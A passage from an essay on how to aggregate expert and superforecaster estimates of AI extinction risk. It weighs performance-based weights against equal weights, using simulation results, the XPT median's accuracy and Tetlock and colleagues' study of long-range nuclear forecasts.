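*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) uses simulations to study this problem, with eight experts and 20 related seed questions. Setting the minimum accuracy to get the best score put almost all the weight on one or two experts, and forecasts on new questions were little or no better than with equal weights. Weights proportional to the experts' scores reduced the forecasting error by 13% to 19%. A score that is too harsh on everyone can still identify the worst experts. These results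 come from artificial data, but they favour keeping everyone's forecasts and weighting them differently over selecting only a few experts.

### The accuracy of the XPT's median

Combining forecasts without weights already improves accuracy considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the XPT participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median also beat a forecast of no change, which individual forecasters had failed to do, but the median did not beat a forecast that extended current trends.

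A researcher would find it difficult to do as well by choosing one person with a good record. If accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.4, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on one set of questions should score only 0.4 standard deviations above average on the next. To expect a full standard deviation next time, the researcher would need someone who had scored 2.5 standard deviations above average, as about one person in a group of 169 would.

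A median gains accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel out. It can't correct errors that nearly everyone makes, such as the XPT participants' underestimates of AI benchmark scores. If most participants were also wrong about extinction in the same direction, the median would be wrong too, however many people the institute recruited. Weighting participants by their accuracy on near-term questions could help with a shared error only if some participants had avoided it and those participants had also been more accurate on the near-term questions.

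### What the weights assume about long-range skill

Weighting people's estimates by their near-term accuracy assumes that those who forecast the next few years well also make smaller errors about extinction. When estimates are independent, the best weight for each is inversely proportional to the variance of that person's error, so the right weights depend on how well near-term accuracy predicts the size of errors about extinction.

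Suppose Nadia's near-term record implies an error with a variance of 1 in log odds, and Tom's implies a variance of 4. If these were their only errors, Nadia's estimate should get four times the weight of Tom's. But extinction estimates also depend on matters that near-term questions barely test, such as whether advanced AI would have any reason to kill everyone. If this adds a variance of 12 to each person's error, the totals are 13 and 16, and Nadia's estimate should get only 1.2 times the weight of Tom's. If she says 3% and he says 0.38%, this change in weights lowers their combined estimate from 2.0% to 1.2%, close to the 1.1% that equal weights would give.

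There is little evidence on how far ahead forecasting skill extends. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of old long-range forecasts, but its results were difficult to learn from, according to the organisation's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. One common difficulty is that forecasts were too vague for anyone to judge later whether they were right.

The most relevant study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups answered precise questions, estimating the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also did this for changes in national borders.

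Experts on nuclear weapons were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire them. Their average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others, and they still had an advantage at 25 years. Expertise didn't help on border questions, where the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors also grew 2.5 times as fast with time on the border questions. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead on one subject but not on another that seems just as suitable for experts. It isn't clear which of these subjects AI extinction resembles.

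The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to an extinction question because it would be a rare disaster. The average estimates were:

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear proliferation experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts were more accurate over both periods that have ended. Giving the experts all the weight would have lowered the 25-year estimate from about 16% to 11%, but the 100-year estimate only from about 41% to 40%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that forecasting skill can't reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097, because the better and worse forecasters agree about how likely it is.

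Their accuracy also depended on the disaster not happening. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a sudden catastrophe will always discredit the top forecasters if they dismissed the risk more than others did. They recommend the logarithmic scoring rule for such questions because it penalizes forecasters who gave tiny probabilities to events that happen.

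The study shows that some forecasting skill can last for 25 years, but not that it extends to events as rare as extinction. The researchers deliberately chose subjects in which 5% to 25% of cases change over 25 years. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' estimate of 3% would both have become zero. The expert sample was also small, with only 11 of the 34 forecasters in 1997 counting as proliferation experts.

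### The case for equal weights

Weighting forecasters equally avoids errors in estimating their skill. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether experts are well calibrated. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, and nobody has answered close to that many AI questions with known outcomes.

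Tetlock and colleagues' results also favour simple averages for long-range forecasts. They compared a simple average with a more complex method that tries to work out how much separate information forecasters have. The complex method was more accurate at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25. Their explanation is that people have useful specialised knowledge about the next decade, while most disagreement about more distant events is noise, which averaging removes.

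Someone who still thinks accuracy should affect the weights could vary them only slightly. If each standard deviation of accuracy raises a person's weight by a fifth of the average weight, the relative spread of the weights is 0.2. Even with a correlation of 0.3 between weights and log odds, the XPT's combined odds would rise by only 28%. Such weights would also do little harm if near-term skill turned out to be irrelevant to extinction.

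Equal weights still depend on the organisers' judgement about whom to invite. If every XPT superforecaster gave their group's median and every AI expert gave theirs, counting each person equally would produce the 0.64% in the first table. With 88 AI experts and 29 superforecasters instead, the result would be 1.8%.
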